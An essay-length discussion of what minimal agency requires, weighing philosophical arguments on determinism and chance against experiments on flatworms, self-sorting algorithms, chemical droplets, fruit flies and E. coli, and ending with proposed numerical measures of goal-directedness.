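In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, the cognitive scientist Tom Froese and his colleagues Karelin and Ikegami take Kim's challenge further. They give the example of Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. If a process in Sid's brain is enough to cause the climb, they argue, his having that goal adds nothing, and nobody could detect its absence. They propose a Participation Criterion, which requires that measurement could in principle distinguish behaviour directed at a goal from behaviour that is not. The difference also can't come from something in the body that already has a sufficient physical explanation.

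Froese and colleagues apply this argument to the autogen, a theoretical model by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. The autogen combines a set of chemical reactions that speed one another up with a shell that assembles itself around them. Each process creates conditions the other needs and stops the other from running to exhaustion. Deacon and his co-author regard this as a simple form of end-directedness. Froese and colleagues reply that chemistry already specifies everything the autogen does, so calling it end-directed makes no difference.

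By the same reasoning, a thermostat has no real goal. Turning its dial from 20 degrees to 18 measurably changes the room's temperature, but the wiring fully explains that change. One could reply that the dial's setting is the thermostat's goal, so an explanation that includes the setting includes the goal. Froese and colleagues think that identifying an end with a physical cause in this way comes close to saying that there are no ends. But identifying one thing with another does not usually eliminate it, just as discovering that water is H₂O did not show that water has no effects.

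Their own theory predicts that when behaviour is directed at an end, the body will undergo changes that cannot be fully predicted from its physical state. They call these changes irruptions and suggest measuring them as a rise in the entropy rate of bodily processes, which is the amount of uncertainty in each new step. For example, if a neuron fires in 90 per cent of time windows, independently each time, its entropy rate is about 0.47 bits per window, but if it fires in half of them, the rate is 1 bit.

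It is hard to say what result would count against irruption theory. An earlier version of the paper, *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, by Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, predicts that end-directedness will speed up thermodynamic entropy production. The later version calls the application to thermodynamics speculative and suggests that irruptions might slow energy use. It also allows an appeal to ends only where nobody has observed an immediate physiological cause, so any advance in physiology could remove the evidence.

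Froese and colleagues also need to explain how unpredictable changes would help Sid get up the hill. They say that the striving does not directly control the changes, but that the body amplifies them and its organisation then narrows the possibilities to suitable behaviour. But that organisation is a physical process of the kind they said would make Sid's end superfluous, and if it selects the suitable behaviour, the end contributes only random variation.

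### The same run twice

Suppose a wheeled robot looks for a lamp roughly as a bacterium looks for food. It goes straight while the light gets brighter and turns in a new direction when the light gets dimmer. It picks each direction with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that computes random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. If someone starts the robot twice with the same seed under the same conditions, it will take the same path both times, so nothing it does settles anything in Steward's sense. But it still finds the lamp if someone moves the lamp or turns the robot round.

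We can replace the generator with a Geiger counter that uses radioactive decays to pick the directions. The path will no longer repeat, but the robot will find the lamp about as often and as quickly as before. Both versions meet the compensation condition equally well, and attributing a goal to the robot is equally useful for predicting either one. If the indeterminacy condition allows only the second version to be an agent, it is too strong. The same problem arises for a computer simulation of an organism run twice from one seed, if we accept that simulations can pursue goals. Measuring entropy wouldn't reliably distinguish the two robots either, since a good generator's output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the procedure and the seed.

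Steward could answer that neither robot is an agent, because neither has any subjectivity. Beebee also attributes to her the bolder claim that a deterministic world would contain nothing organised well enough to behave as people and goats do. On this view, such a world would differ from ours in more than whether the word "agent" applied to anything in it. The robot doesn't refute this claim, since a goat is far more complex. But determinism does not stop the robot from finding the lamp, so Steward would have to say what a goat does that a deterministic system could not.

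Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance Levin adopts, was a compatibilist who thought free will and agency could exist in a deterministic world. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he imagines two chess programs playing a long series of games on a deterministic computer. Restarting the computer with the same seed would repeat every game move for move. Even so, it makes sense to ask whether the losing program could have castled in a particular game. To find out, we look at what it does in slightly different positions, or with a different number from the random-number generator, because replaying the identical game would not show what the program is able to do.

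Dennett also argues that determinism does not make everything unavoidable. A hare that sees a fox and runs away has avoided being eaten, even if the state of the world a million years ago guaranteed that it would escape. This counts as avoidance because the hare can detect the danger and respond.

According to Clarke, Steward agrees that "she could have decided otherwise" often means only that nobody forced the person and that her capacity for making decisions was working normally. But Steward denies that such a capacity is enough to make an agent the source of an action. The robot and the chess programs can pursue goals without being sources in her sense. If agency is just the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, she needs a further reason to require more.

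Christian List argues that an agent can have alternative possibilities even if physics is deterministic. Suppose a dog at a fork in a path smells food on both sides. Two physical states of its brain and body, s₁ and s₂, could both underlie this psychological state. Under the laws of physics, s₁ leads to the dog going left and s₂ leads to it going right. The psychological state therefore has two possible futures, even though each physical state has only one. List argues that choosing belongs to the psychological level, so whether the dog can act otherwise depends on the possibilities at that level.

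An incompatibilist will reply that the dog is actually in s₁ or s₂, and that this settles where it goes. List calls his view "compatibilist libertarianism" (libertarianism is the view that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism). In *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, Sekatskaya (2024) argues that List's view is consistent only if we treat it as a form of classical compatibilism.

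List's kind of openness would not work as a criterion for minimal agency. If we describe a coin only as "spinning in the air", it too has two possible futures. List can exclude the coin, because explaining how it lands does not require beliefs or goals. But then we have to know that something is an agent before its open possibilities count as options.

### Chance, luck and control

Indeterminacy might harm agents, whether or not they need it. In *The Truth in Compatibilism and the truth of Libertarianism* (2009), Steward discusses the common suggestion that an open future would add only chance, not control, to an agent's activity. Shabo, in *The Two-Stage Luck Objection* (2018), calls this kind of objection the leading challenge to libertarianism.

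Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* gives the example of Maddy, who decides to get up from a comfortable couch for a beer but almost decides not to. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen suggested imagining that God returns the world to exactly the same state a thousand times and lets it run on. Suppose Maddy gets up in 700 of the replays and stays on the couch in 300. Her desires and character are the same in every replay up to the moment of decision, so nothing about her beforehand explains why she gets up in one and stays on the couch in another, and the difference looks like luck.

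Steward's limited requirement removes part of the problem. She does not require that someone with every reason to do A could have done B, so her agents need not be liable to act against their own best judgement. They need only be able not to perform the particular action. But van Inwagen's replays can be applied to this ability too. If a cow drinks at a given moment in some replays and not in others, with nothing different beforehand, it is still hard to see how the cow controls whether it drinks.

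Steward might also reject the idea of a fixed 70 per cent chance. Beebee explains that Steward wants a more radical indeterminism than most philosophers mean by the word, one in which the laws limit what an agent can do but do not fix even the probability that the agent will do it. Standard quantum theory fixes such probabilities, so it does not provide the openness Steward wants. Beebee adds that Steward's arguments about settling and top-down causation do not show that agents need this openness, because those arguments require only that earlier conditions do not guarantee the action.

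Compatibilists may have a problem with luck too. If agency is possible whether or not determinism is true, there could be agents whose actions depend partly on chance, and compatibilists need to explain how such agents have control. McKenna (2025) argues that compatibilists face the same problem as libertarians, and that they can't solve it by appealing to an agent's responsiveness to reasons, as they usually do.

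Two-stage models limit chance to helping produce the options, from which the agent then chooses according to its goals. One example is a 1995 model by the philosopher Alfred Mele, mentioned in Information Philosopher's *Alfred Mele*. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defends another in *Free Agents* (2023), which Froese and colleagues quote. In Mitchell's version, random fluctuations make the activity of an organism's neural networks more variable, which can "jostle them out of the ruts of habit" and into new states, but individual quantum events do not decide what the organism does.

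Suppose a fox finds its usual gap in a fence blocked. If it keeps trying the same gap, it will never get through. Now suppose other routes come to mind at random, each with an independent one in five chance of being passable. If the fox commits to the first, it has a 20 per cent chance of getting through. If it can check ten and pick one that works, its chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Which routes come to mind is a matter of luck, but the fox's success depends mostly on its ability to check them.

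In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) goes further and argues that the choice itself can be both open and under the agent's control, so that it is neither predetermined nor a matter of luck. He distinguishes five versions of the luck objection. One is that if physics fixes the probabilities of an agent's actions, the agent does not control which one occurs. Another is that the agent disappears from the explanation.

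Two-stage models show that an agent can use chance without losing control, but they don't show that the chance has to be real. The fox would do just as well if a pseudorandom generator like the robot's produced its possible routes. The only clear disadvantage would be against an opponent who could work out the seed. For example, a hare that zigzagged deterministically would be easier to catch if the fox could calculate its next turn, but foxes can't do that.

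## Experiments on cells, droplets, algorithms and flies

Experimenters have put real systems in positions similar to that of the imaginary fox at the blocked fence. Some have blocked a system's usual route to an outcome to see whether it finds another. Others have removed everything that might prompt a response to see whether the system's behaviour still varies.

### Flatworms in barium

Barium chloride blocks potassium channels, which nerve cells and many other cells need to control their voltage. When researchers put a flatworm (*Dugesia japonica*) in a weak solution of it, the worm's head disintegrates. The worm then grows a new head that the barium does not harm, while still in the solution. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, used this as a model of how animals acquire tolerance to an environment. They found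 that fairly few genes had changed their activity. The gene for an ion channel called TRPMa was among them, and had become more active.

This looks like a good case of compensation, because the worm returns to its usual anatomy while the disturbance continues. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* argues that flatworms are unlikely to have met barium often enough to have evolved a built-in response. It asks how the cells know which of their many genes to adjust.

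The 2019 experiment had no control for regeneration itself, which changes the activity of many genes with or without barium. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026) added one. The researchers kept 50 worms in separate dishes of barium solution and 35 in plain water. After 23 days they measured gene activity in 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium, six that had stayed whole in water, and six that had grown in water from tails shed by dividing worms. Compared with the whole worms, the barium worms differed in 132 of about 39,700 genes, and the tail-grown worms differed in 1,853. Only 42 genes were on both lists, so regeneration alone does not seem to explain the other 90 changes in the barium worms. Several of the affected genes help move ions across cell membranes.

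The control is not a perfect match, though, because the tail-grown worms had to rebuild most of a body and the barium worms only a head. Worms beheaded with a blade and left in water would have been a closer comparison. Kapsetaki and colleagues also suggest that some of the active immune genes may be a response to bacteria feeding on the remains of the old head. They sampled only worms that had fully regenerated, so the results don't cover the worms that died.

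Cells may also find the right genes in a simpler way, by adjusting their ion channels whenever their internal balance of ions leaves its normal range. Barium would then be one more cause of imbalance, and the cells would not need to recognise it, just as a thermostat does not need to recognise that guests have warmed the room. To distinguish this from a search through possible responses, researchers would have to follow gene activity in one worm over time, but the measurement destroys the worm. The worm meets the compensation condition on either explanation, but its cells do less problem-solving if the simpler one is right.

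The worms also vary. Those in the barium experiment were clones kept in the same conditions, yet their gene activity fell into two groups, one of ten worms and one of two. Kapsetaki and colleagues call this suggestive, since the smaller group had only two worms. *Girardia dorotocephala*, another flatworm, varies more visibly. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, researchers cut off these worms' heads and briefly blocked the channels between neighbouring cells. Some worms grew heads shaped like those of other species, apparently at random, although their genes were normal. The genes and the treatment together therefore did not determine the shape, but unnoticed differences between the worms may have. The variation also does not help the worm reach its usual goal of regrowing its own species' head.

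### Numbers that sort themselves

A living worm may always have a mechanism that nobody has discovered yet. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) wanted a system that could not contain one, so they chose sorting algorithms, short programs that put a list of numbers in order. Normally one program moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each of 100 numbers its own rule and limited information about the others. Under the "bubble" rule, a number swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Under the "insertion" rule, it swaps only with the neighbour on its left, and only once the numbers to its left are in order. Under the "selection" rule, it can swap directly with a distant number in its target position.

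The disturbance was to freeze some of the numbers. A movable frozen number never starts a swap, but others can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. The table gives the average number of breaks in the final order over 100 runs.

| Rule and kind of frozen number | 1 frozen | 2 frozen | 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
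| Selection, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

As a control, Zhang and colleagues also ran the ordinary, centrally directed versions with frozen numbers, and these ended with more breaks. The self-sorting arrays therefore have some persistence, and also some plasticity, since they reach the same order from any starting arrangement.

More strikingly, Zhang and colleagues claim that the arrays show delayed gratification, which Levin and Resnik associate with more capable agents. They measured "sortedness", the share of numbers that are larger than the one just before them, and found that it sometimes fell before it rose further. A system moving at random would do this too, so they checked whether the effect grew with more obstacles. The delayed gratification score for the bubble rule rose from 0.24 with nothing frozen to 0.37 with three frozen numbers,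 and for the insertion rule from 1.1 to 1.19. The selection rule showed no clear trend. They concluded that the first two rules backtrack more when they meet frozen numbers.

But the backtracking may come from the way they measured progress. In the row 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order (2, 4 and 1, 3). If the 4 and the 1 swap, the row becomes 2, 1, 4, 3, and only one neighbouring pair is in order, so sortedness falls. Yet the swap reduces the number of pairs, neighbouring or not, in which the larger number comes first. There were three such pairs before the swap (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3), and it corrects one of them without creating any new ones, which leaves two.

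The same is true of every swap under the bubble and insertion rules, with or without frozen numbers, because both rules only exchange neighbours that are in the wrong order. By this count the array never moves away from its goal, just as the marble's total energy keeps falling while it rolls over a small bump. The score also does not record how often an array backtracks. It divides the net gain after a dip by the size of the dip, so an array that loses two points and then gains three scores 0.5, however rarely this happens.

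The arrays in the table also do not always find a way round the obstacle. Under the bubble rule, nothing can get past an immovable number, so the array can only sort the stretch on each side of it separately. That would usually leave about two breaks for each immovable number, one on either side, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues found. The selection rule leaves about one break for each immovable number, as we would expect if all the other numbers were in order around it. So selection, the rule that seems to get round immovable numbers, is the one with no clear trend in delayed gratification.

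In the recorded conversation *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, from Thoughtforms Life, Friston describes the sorting as self-organisation that lowers some energy function. He says that one may then describe the numbers as making inferences, but that one can simulate comparable processes, such as protein folding, without doing so. For the bubble and insertion rules, the number of wrongly ordered pairs is one such energy function.

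Levin told Friston that another result had surprised him most. When half the numbers followed one rule and half another, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster partway through the sorting, although no rule refers to any other number's rule. The share of neighbours with the same rule started at about 0.5, rose to a peak of between 0.65 and 0.72 depending on which two rules were paired, and fell back to about 0.5. In control runs, where both labels stood for the same rule, the peak was between 0.57 and 0.65. Levin wondered whether the numbers in effect prefer predictable neighbours. Zhang and colleagues had already found evidence for a simpler explanation. The selection rule needs about 1,100 swaps to sort an array and the other two about 2,450, so numbers that follow it reach their places first and end up side by side.

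Critics have objected to these claims outside the scientific journals. The podcaster Brett Hall (2026), in *Ep 259*, considers the work quite a departure from Levin's research on worms. In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim develops a criticism credited to Hall, arguing that researchers are no longer studying the original algorithm once each number follows its own rule, and that simple local rules have been known for decades to produce complex patterns. This is a reasonable objection to calling the clustering a hidden ability of familiar algorithms, since only the altered version can mix rules. It doesn't apply in the same way to the results with frozen numbers, because the ordinary versions also showed dips in sortedness.

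*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) objects more generally that living systems manufacture themselves and so can set their own goals, while algorithms cannot. One of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments shows why it matters where a goal comes from. They mixed numbers programmed to sort in ascending order with numbers programmed to sort in descending order, and one such array settled at a sortedness of 42.5 per cent. This result was stable, but no number was programmed to reach it, and it was not the goal of the people who wrote the rules.

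The arrays do badly on the second condition. Zhang and colleagues stress that the algorithms are deterministic, and under the bubble rule a number's next move depends only on its own value and its neighbours'. The order in which the numbers act may vary from run to run, because each ran as a separate thread and the operating system normally decides which thread goes next. But that variation comes from the computer, and the array does not use it.

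### Droplets in a maze

Zhang and colleagues compare their arrays to chemical droplets that find their way through mazes. In the best-known experiment, published in 2010, István Lagzi, Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues filled a small maze with an alkaline solution, put a block of acid-soaked gel at the exit, and placed an oily droplet containing a fatty acid at the entrance. The droplet took the shortest route to the acid.

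The fatty acid lowers the surface tension around the droplet, but less so where the surroundings are more acidic. Surface tension is therefore higher on the side facing the exit, and the droplet moves that way. The droplet carries the chemical that drives it, so unlike the marble, it meets the requirement that an agent spend energy.

But the spread of the acid largely determines the route before the droplet moves. Acid spreads from the exit along every open corridor and arrives first by the shortest one. A dead end has no outlet at its far end, so its acidity soon becomes nearly uniform and there is little to draw the droplet in. The droplet only has to move towards more acid at each point. James's iron filings would also get round the card if the magnet's pull came round its edges.

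A better test would be a maze in which the droplet had to move away from the acid first, as the frog under the jar has to swim down before it can come up. Nothing in the mechanism suggests that the droplet could do this. If someone moved the acid to another exit, the droplet would follow once the acid had spread again, much as the marble rolls to the new lowest point when the bowl is tilted. The droplet also has no memory of its route, so its current surroundings determine its motion, apart from small disturbances in the liquid.

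### Flies with nothing to look at

The most discussed experiment on the second condition used fruit flies. In 2007 Alexander Maye, Björn Brembs and colleagues attached flies to a device that measured how hard they tried to turn left or right. The flies flew on the spot inside a plain white drum, and their attempts to turn had no effect on what they saw. They kept suddenly trying to turn, although they should have flown steadily if their behaviour were only a response to what they saw.

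The variation in the flies' turns could have been noise, either in the recording equipment or in a nervous system that would otherwise do the same thing every time. In the simplest kind of noise, a turn is equally likely at every moment, whatever has happened before. If turns came once a second on average, about one gap in 22,000 would last more than ten seconds. The flies' turns came in bursts with long pauses between them, and these bursts contained shorter bursts. If gap lengths followed a power law with the same average and an exponent of 1.5, about one in 160 would last more than ten seconds.

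Maye and colleagues also tested how well a fly's earlier turning predicted what it did next. Finding an earlier moment that resembled the present one improved the forecast, though only for a short time ahead, whereas it would not for simple noise. They concluded that the turns come from brain circuits that form an unstable, nonlinear system, in which small differences grow.

Such a system can be fully deterministic. One example multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, then by four, and repeats this with each result. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. The sequence never settles down, and a tiny error in the starting number soon ruins any forecast, but each value completely fixes the next. Maye and colleagues imitated the flies' pattern with a computer model based on a nonlinear rule. The order they found in the turns therefore makes simple noise less likely,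 but it doesn't make physical indeterminism more likely and, if anything, leaves less for pure chance to explain. Random events in the fly's neurons may also contribute, since an unstable system would amplify them, but the recordings cannot show whether those events are undetermined.

The flies do meet the second condition on a weaker reading, because their inner state helps determine what they do when their surroundings stay the same. The experiment could not test the first condition, because the white drum gave a fly nothing to reach. In other experiments, where a fly's attempts to turn rotate the drum, flies can keep a dark stripe in front of them and correct its position when it drifts. So flies can compensate, and their behavior also varies without a stimulus. Sudden turns probably help a free fly search for food, but a tethered fly in a white drum has nothing to find.

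### Runs and tumbles

In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, by contrast, researchers have measured both variation and the pursuit of a goal in the same behaviour. The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims with several flagella. When the motors at their bases all turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell in a fairly straight run. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles and ends up pointing in a new direction.

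In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells with a microscope that moved to keep them in view. In a uniform liquid, the cells swam at about 14 micrometres per second. Runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average and tumbles 0.14 seconds, and the average change of direction was 68 degrees. A run that had already lasted two seconds was about as likely to end in the next moment as one that had just begun, much as a fluorine-18 atom's chance of decaying doesn't depend on its age.

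Unlike the atom's chance of decay, the cell's chance of tumbling changes with conditions. When Berg and Brown put cells in a gradient of a chemical that attracts them, runs towards higher concentrations lasted longer than runs in a uniform liquid, while runs towards lower concentrations lasted about as long. A tumble leaves the cell facing a new direction, which may be better or worse, and the cell keeps going for longer if the concentration rises. It can therefore move towards food without steering towards it.

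A simplified example shows why this is enough. Suppose a cell can swim only up or down the gradient and picks the direction of each run at random. If its upward runs last 1.2 seconds on average and its downward runs 0.86, it gains 17 micrometres on an average upward run and loses 12 on an average downward run. Allowing for the time spent tumbling, it moves up the gradient at about 2 micrometres per second, a seventh of its swimming speed.

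To do this, the cell has to detect whether conditions are improving. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the whole cell turned with the motor, and gave them very short pulses of attractant. For about a second after a pulse, the motor was more likely than usual to turn anticlockwise, as it does in a run. For the next three seconds or so it was slightly less likely than usual to do so, and the two effects cancelled out. In effect, the cell compares the last second with the three seconds before it, so a constant concentration makes no difference.

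### How the cell returns to its baseline

The comparison depends on a fast reaction and a slow one. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA. Active CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then binds to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, and within a fraction of a second the cell tumbles less.

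The slow reaction undoes this. An enzyme called CheR adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them, mainly from active receptors. Let m be the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and A the activity of the receptors. In a simple version of a model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997, m changes at the rate

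dm/dt = R − B·A

Here R is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, and B measures how quickly CheB removes them. The number of methyl groups, m, stops changing only when A = R/B, which does not depend on the attractant concentration. For example, suppose R is 0.01 per second and B is 0.03, so the resting activity is one third. If an attractant lowers the activity to 0.1, the receptors gain methyl groups at 0.007 per second. The gain slows as the activity rises, and stops when the activity is back at one third. Engineers call this integral feedback, because m adds up the error over time. The methyl groups also serve as the cell's memory, since their number reflects the recent attractant concentration.

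The return to baseline could instead be a coincidence that depends on the cell having exactly the right amount of each enzyme. In 1999 Uri Alon, Leibler and colleagues tested this by making *E. coli* cells with up to about fifty times the normal amount of CheR. When they suddenly added aspartate, an amino acid that attracts the bacteria, normal cells almost stopped tumbling and then returned to their earlier rate over several minutes. The extra CheR greatly changed both the resting rate of tumbling and the recovery time, but the cells still returned to their own resting rate. The equation predicts this, because more CheR raises R, and with it the resting activity R/B, without making the resting activity depend on the attractant. The return is less exact for some other attractants, such as serine.

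The tumbling rate therefore meets the compensation condition about as clearly as the temperature of a room with a thermostat does. The cell doesn't store its setpoint separately, but an experimenter can change the resting rate by changing the amount of CheR.

However, a steady tumbling rate is useful to a bacterium mainly because it keeps the cell sensitive. Once the cell has adapted to a richer background, a further small rise in concentration will lengthen its runs again. The feedback that holds the tumbling rate steady thus helps the cell with a second task, climbing towards food, which it does less reliably. A cell may swim the wrong way several times in a row, though the measurements show that cells drift in the right direction on average. If something turns the cell round, its later runs will still tend to take it up the gradient, so it is persistent in this task too.

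*E. coli* also meets the second condition if that means depending on more than the present surroundings. Two cells at the same concentration will behave differently if one has just come from a poorer place and the other from a richer one. In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach says that the simplest control systems act only on the present state, while cells are agents because they control future states by modelling future paths. This may overstate what *E. coli* does. Its mechanism compares two stretches of the past and makes no separate forecast, although longer runs help only if the recent trend continues.

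It is less clear that the cell meets the condition in the strict sense. When a run ends depends on the random-looking movements of a limited number of molecules around the motor, and watching bacteria cannot show whether the laws of nature fully determine those movements.

### Chemotaxis as a weighing of goals

The philosopher Hugh Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, doubts that climbing a gradient shows agency. If natural selection has already fixed how the cell will respond to each stimulus, Desmond argues, then selection is the real cause of the behaviour, just as the designer is the real cause of what a robot lawnmower does. For Desmond, an organism is an agent when its inherited goals conflict and don't determine what it should do, so it has to decide for itself. Desmond's example is a grazing gazelle that sees a lion approaching. It can't feed and flee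 at once, and the right moment to run depends on how hungry and how fast it is, and whether it has young nearby.

*E. coli* can be in a similar position because it has several kinds of receptor. Tar responds to aspartate, which attracts the cell, and to some metal ions, which repel it. Tsr responds to serine, which attracts, and to leucine, which repels. The receptors form clusters in which the state of one can affect the output of the whole. Desmond reports that the cells show "pausing behavior" when different signals push in opposite directions. Chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, also fits poorly with the idea of a simple food-finding device, because how strongly a substance attracts bacteria is only loosely related to how much it helps them grow.

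Desmond leaves open whether the bacterium deliberates, because the answer depends on whether natural selection has also fixed how the cell resolves such conflicts. If the exact arrangement of receptors is unique to the individual cell, that would be a reason to treat the cell as the source of its behaviour.

The known mechanism somewhat supports the more sceptical answer. The receptors in a cluster all act on CheA, so a cell that meets both an attractant and a repellent can combine the two signals into a single level of CheA activity, which sets its chance of tumbling. By Desmond's standard, this looks more like calculation than deliberation. Desmond compares mechanical judging to a judge who follows fixed rules for reducing a sentence, and says that whoever wrote the rules did the real deliberating.

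The standard also has an odd result. Suppose two bacteria have identical receptor clusters and behave identically, but one inherited the arrangement through natural selection and the other has it by accident of growth. Desmond's account could count only the second as an agent, even though both cells can do the same things.

In Desmond's view, an organism that settled a conflict without any decisive input from its senses would be showing "noise" or random choice, not deliberation. Deliberation depends on how the organism processes what it senses.

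### Whether chance must serve the goal

Levin does not say whether his two conditions have to be connected. If they do not, the thermostat with the radioactive delay counts as an agent. A stricter version would require that the randomness help the system reach its goal.

We can test whether a system relies on chance by changing the chance and seeing whether the system does worse. The thermostat's delay fails this test, but a bacterium's tumbling passes. If the bacterium's chance of tumbling were fixed and no longer responded to changes in concentration, the cell would swim about without climbing the gradient. Mutants that only run and never tumble are also poor at finding food. The cell needs to vary its direction and to control how often it does so.

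Nobody has established whether the flatworms meet the linked condition. They do if their cells try out patterns of gene activity partly at random and keep the ones that restore the balance of ions, because chance then helps them reach the goal too, but not if an ordinary feedback loop takes the cells straight to the solution.

But the linked condition is too strong as a requirement for all agents, because it would exclude an animal that sees food and walks straight to it. Trying directions at random is a good method for a cell that cannot tell in advance which way is better. A system with better information needs this method less, and a bacterium that could see the food would be no less an agent if it stopped tumbling.

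The linked condition also changes the meaning of the second condition. A system passes the test if variation helps it and it regulates that variation. The lamp-seeking robot passes with either of its sources of random directions, so physical indeterminism is no longer required. The second condition then describes only one way of meeting the first, in which a system reaches its goal by controlling how much it varies.

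| System | Reaches a goal despite disturbance | Not fixed by local causes | Variation serves the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatworms in barium | Yes, they regrow a head that tolerates it | Clones vary, for unknown reasons | Unknown |
| Self-sorting arrays | Partly, with breaks in the order around frozen numbers | No, apart from the timing of moves | No |
| Droplets in a maze | Weakly, by following a gradient that has already spread round the walls | No | No |
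| Tethered fruit flies | Not tested in the white drum, though flies can hold a stripe in view | Yes, through inner state; physical indeterminism not shown | Plausible but not tested |
| *E. coli* | Yes, for its tumbling rate and, less reliably, for climbing towards food | Yes, through a memory of a few seconds; physical indeterminism not shown | Yes |

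## Measuring agency, and where each measure puts its zero

A bacterium climbing towards food compensates for disturbances better than a droplet in a maze, but this ranking doesn't show how far either is from having no agency at all. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens pointed out that numbers mean different things on different kinds of scale. The places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. The runner in third place may have finished a second or a minute behind the runner in second, and coming last doesn't mean that a runner covered no distance.

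The Celsius scale has equal steps, but its zero is the freezing point of water, and many things are colder. The kelvin scale has steps of the same size and starts from absolute zero, where there is no more heat to remove. Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero like this. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, since the two temperatures are about 293 and 283 kelvins.

Absolute zero is a physical limit, not a point chosen for convenience. Different gases shrink as they cool, and their volumes all extrapolate to zero at about −273 °C, which thermodynamics later explained. Thermodynamics also implies that no finite series of steps can cool anything to that temperature. A scale can therefore have a true zero that nothing reaches, so whether agency has a zero is a separate question from whether anything has zero agency.

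Levin's axis of persuadability is ordinal. It ranks the clock, the homeostatic circuit, the pigeon and the person, but it has no unit, and ranking last doesn't give the clock a value of zero. One possible numerical measure is how much an experimenter has to know about a system's machinery to change its behaviour. That quantity falls from the clock to the person, so its natural zero would be at the human end. To put the zero at the clock's end, we would have to measure how much less the experimenter needs to know than they would to rewire the system. If nothing works better than rewiring a clock, the difference is zero. Most proposed numerical measures similarly get their zero by comparing the system with a baseline.

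### Better than blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, use a random search as the baseline. They compare the average cost of reaching a goal by a random walk, τ_blind, with the average cost for the system itself, τ_agent:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

K can be calculated from steps, time or energy. If a blind search needs 1,000 steps and the system needs 10, K is 2. If the system also needs 1,000 steps, K is zero and the system does no better than chance. If it needs 10,000, K is −1 and the system does worse than chance. James's iron filings, stuck behind the card, never reach the magnet, while something moving at random eventually would, so their K is minus infinity.

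This makes K more like the decibel scale than the kelvin scale. Zero decibels is a reference level near the quietest sound people can hear, and fainter sounds have negative values. Chis-Ciure and Levin present K as a measure of intelligence, not of agency. Someone who searches for a lost key in random places may score zero while clearly pursuing a goal.

They estimate that an amoeba crawling 100 micrometres towards a chemical signal has a K of about 2.2, because it takes about 100 seconds and a random walk would take roughly 17,500. They estimate a K of about 21 for the flatworms that regrow their heads in barium. They suppose that a worm has to find the right ten genes among the roughly 2,700 whose activity changed, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, and the worms took 37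 days.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this baseline very conservative, but it depends heavily on the number of genes. Kapsetaki and colleagues later found 132 genes that differ, and there are only about 3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose ten of them, which lowers K from 21 to about 8. If the cells instead correct their ion balance by ordinary feedback, they are not choosing among sets of genes, and it is hard to say what a blind search would be.

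The marble's K depends on whether the slope counts as a physical constraint. Suppose the marble starts at the rim of a narrow trough, ten steps from the bottom, and the trough is full of oil so that the marble doesn't overshoot. A blind searcher that moves at random but cannot leave the trough takes 100 steps on average to reach the bottom. The marble takes 10, so its K is 1. But Chis-Ciure and Levin require the blind searcher to face the same physical constraints as the system. If the slope is one of those constraints, the blind searcher can only go down too, so it also takes 10 steps and K is zero. The formula doesn't specify whether the slope is part of the problem or part of how the marble solves it.

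### Persistence and plasticity as numbers

The biologists Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put numbers on the two traditional signs of a goal. They measure persistence by how much more often a system moves towards its goal than chance would predict:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the number of all moves, and R is the probability that a random move would go towards the goal. A system that always moves towards its goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0. When Lee and McShea applied the formula to *E. coli* swimming in a channel with a chemical attractant at one end, persistence was only about 0.04 along most of the channel. With R at 0.5, this means about 52 of every 100 half-second moves went towards the attractant. The bacterium is one of the clearest cases of a simple system pursuing a goal, yet it scores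 almost the same as something with no goal.

An agent may also score exactly zero in some places but not others. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person looking for a pizza in a large field, who can smell it from up to 10 metres away. Beyond that distance, the person's persistence is zero, but they are still an agent and still want the pizza.

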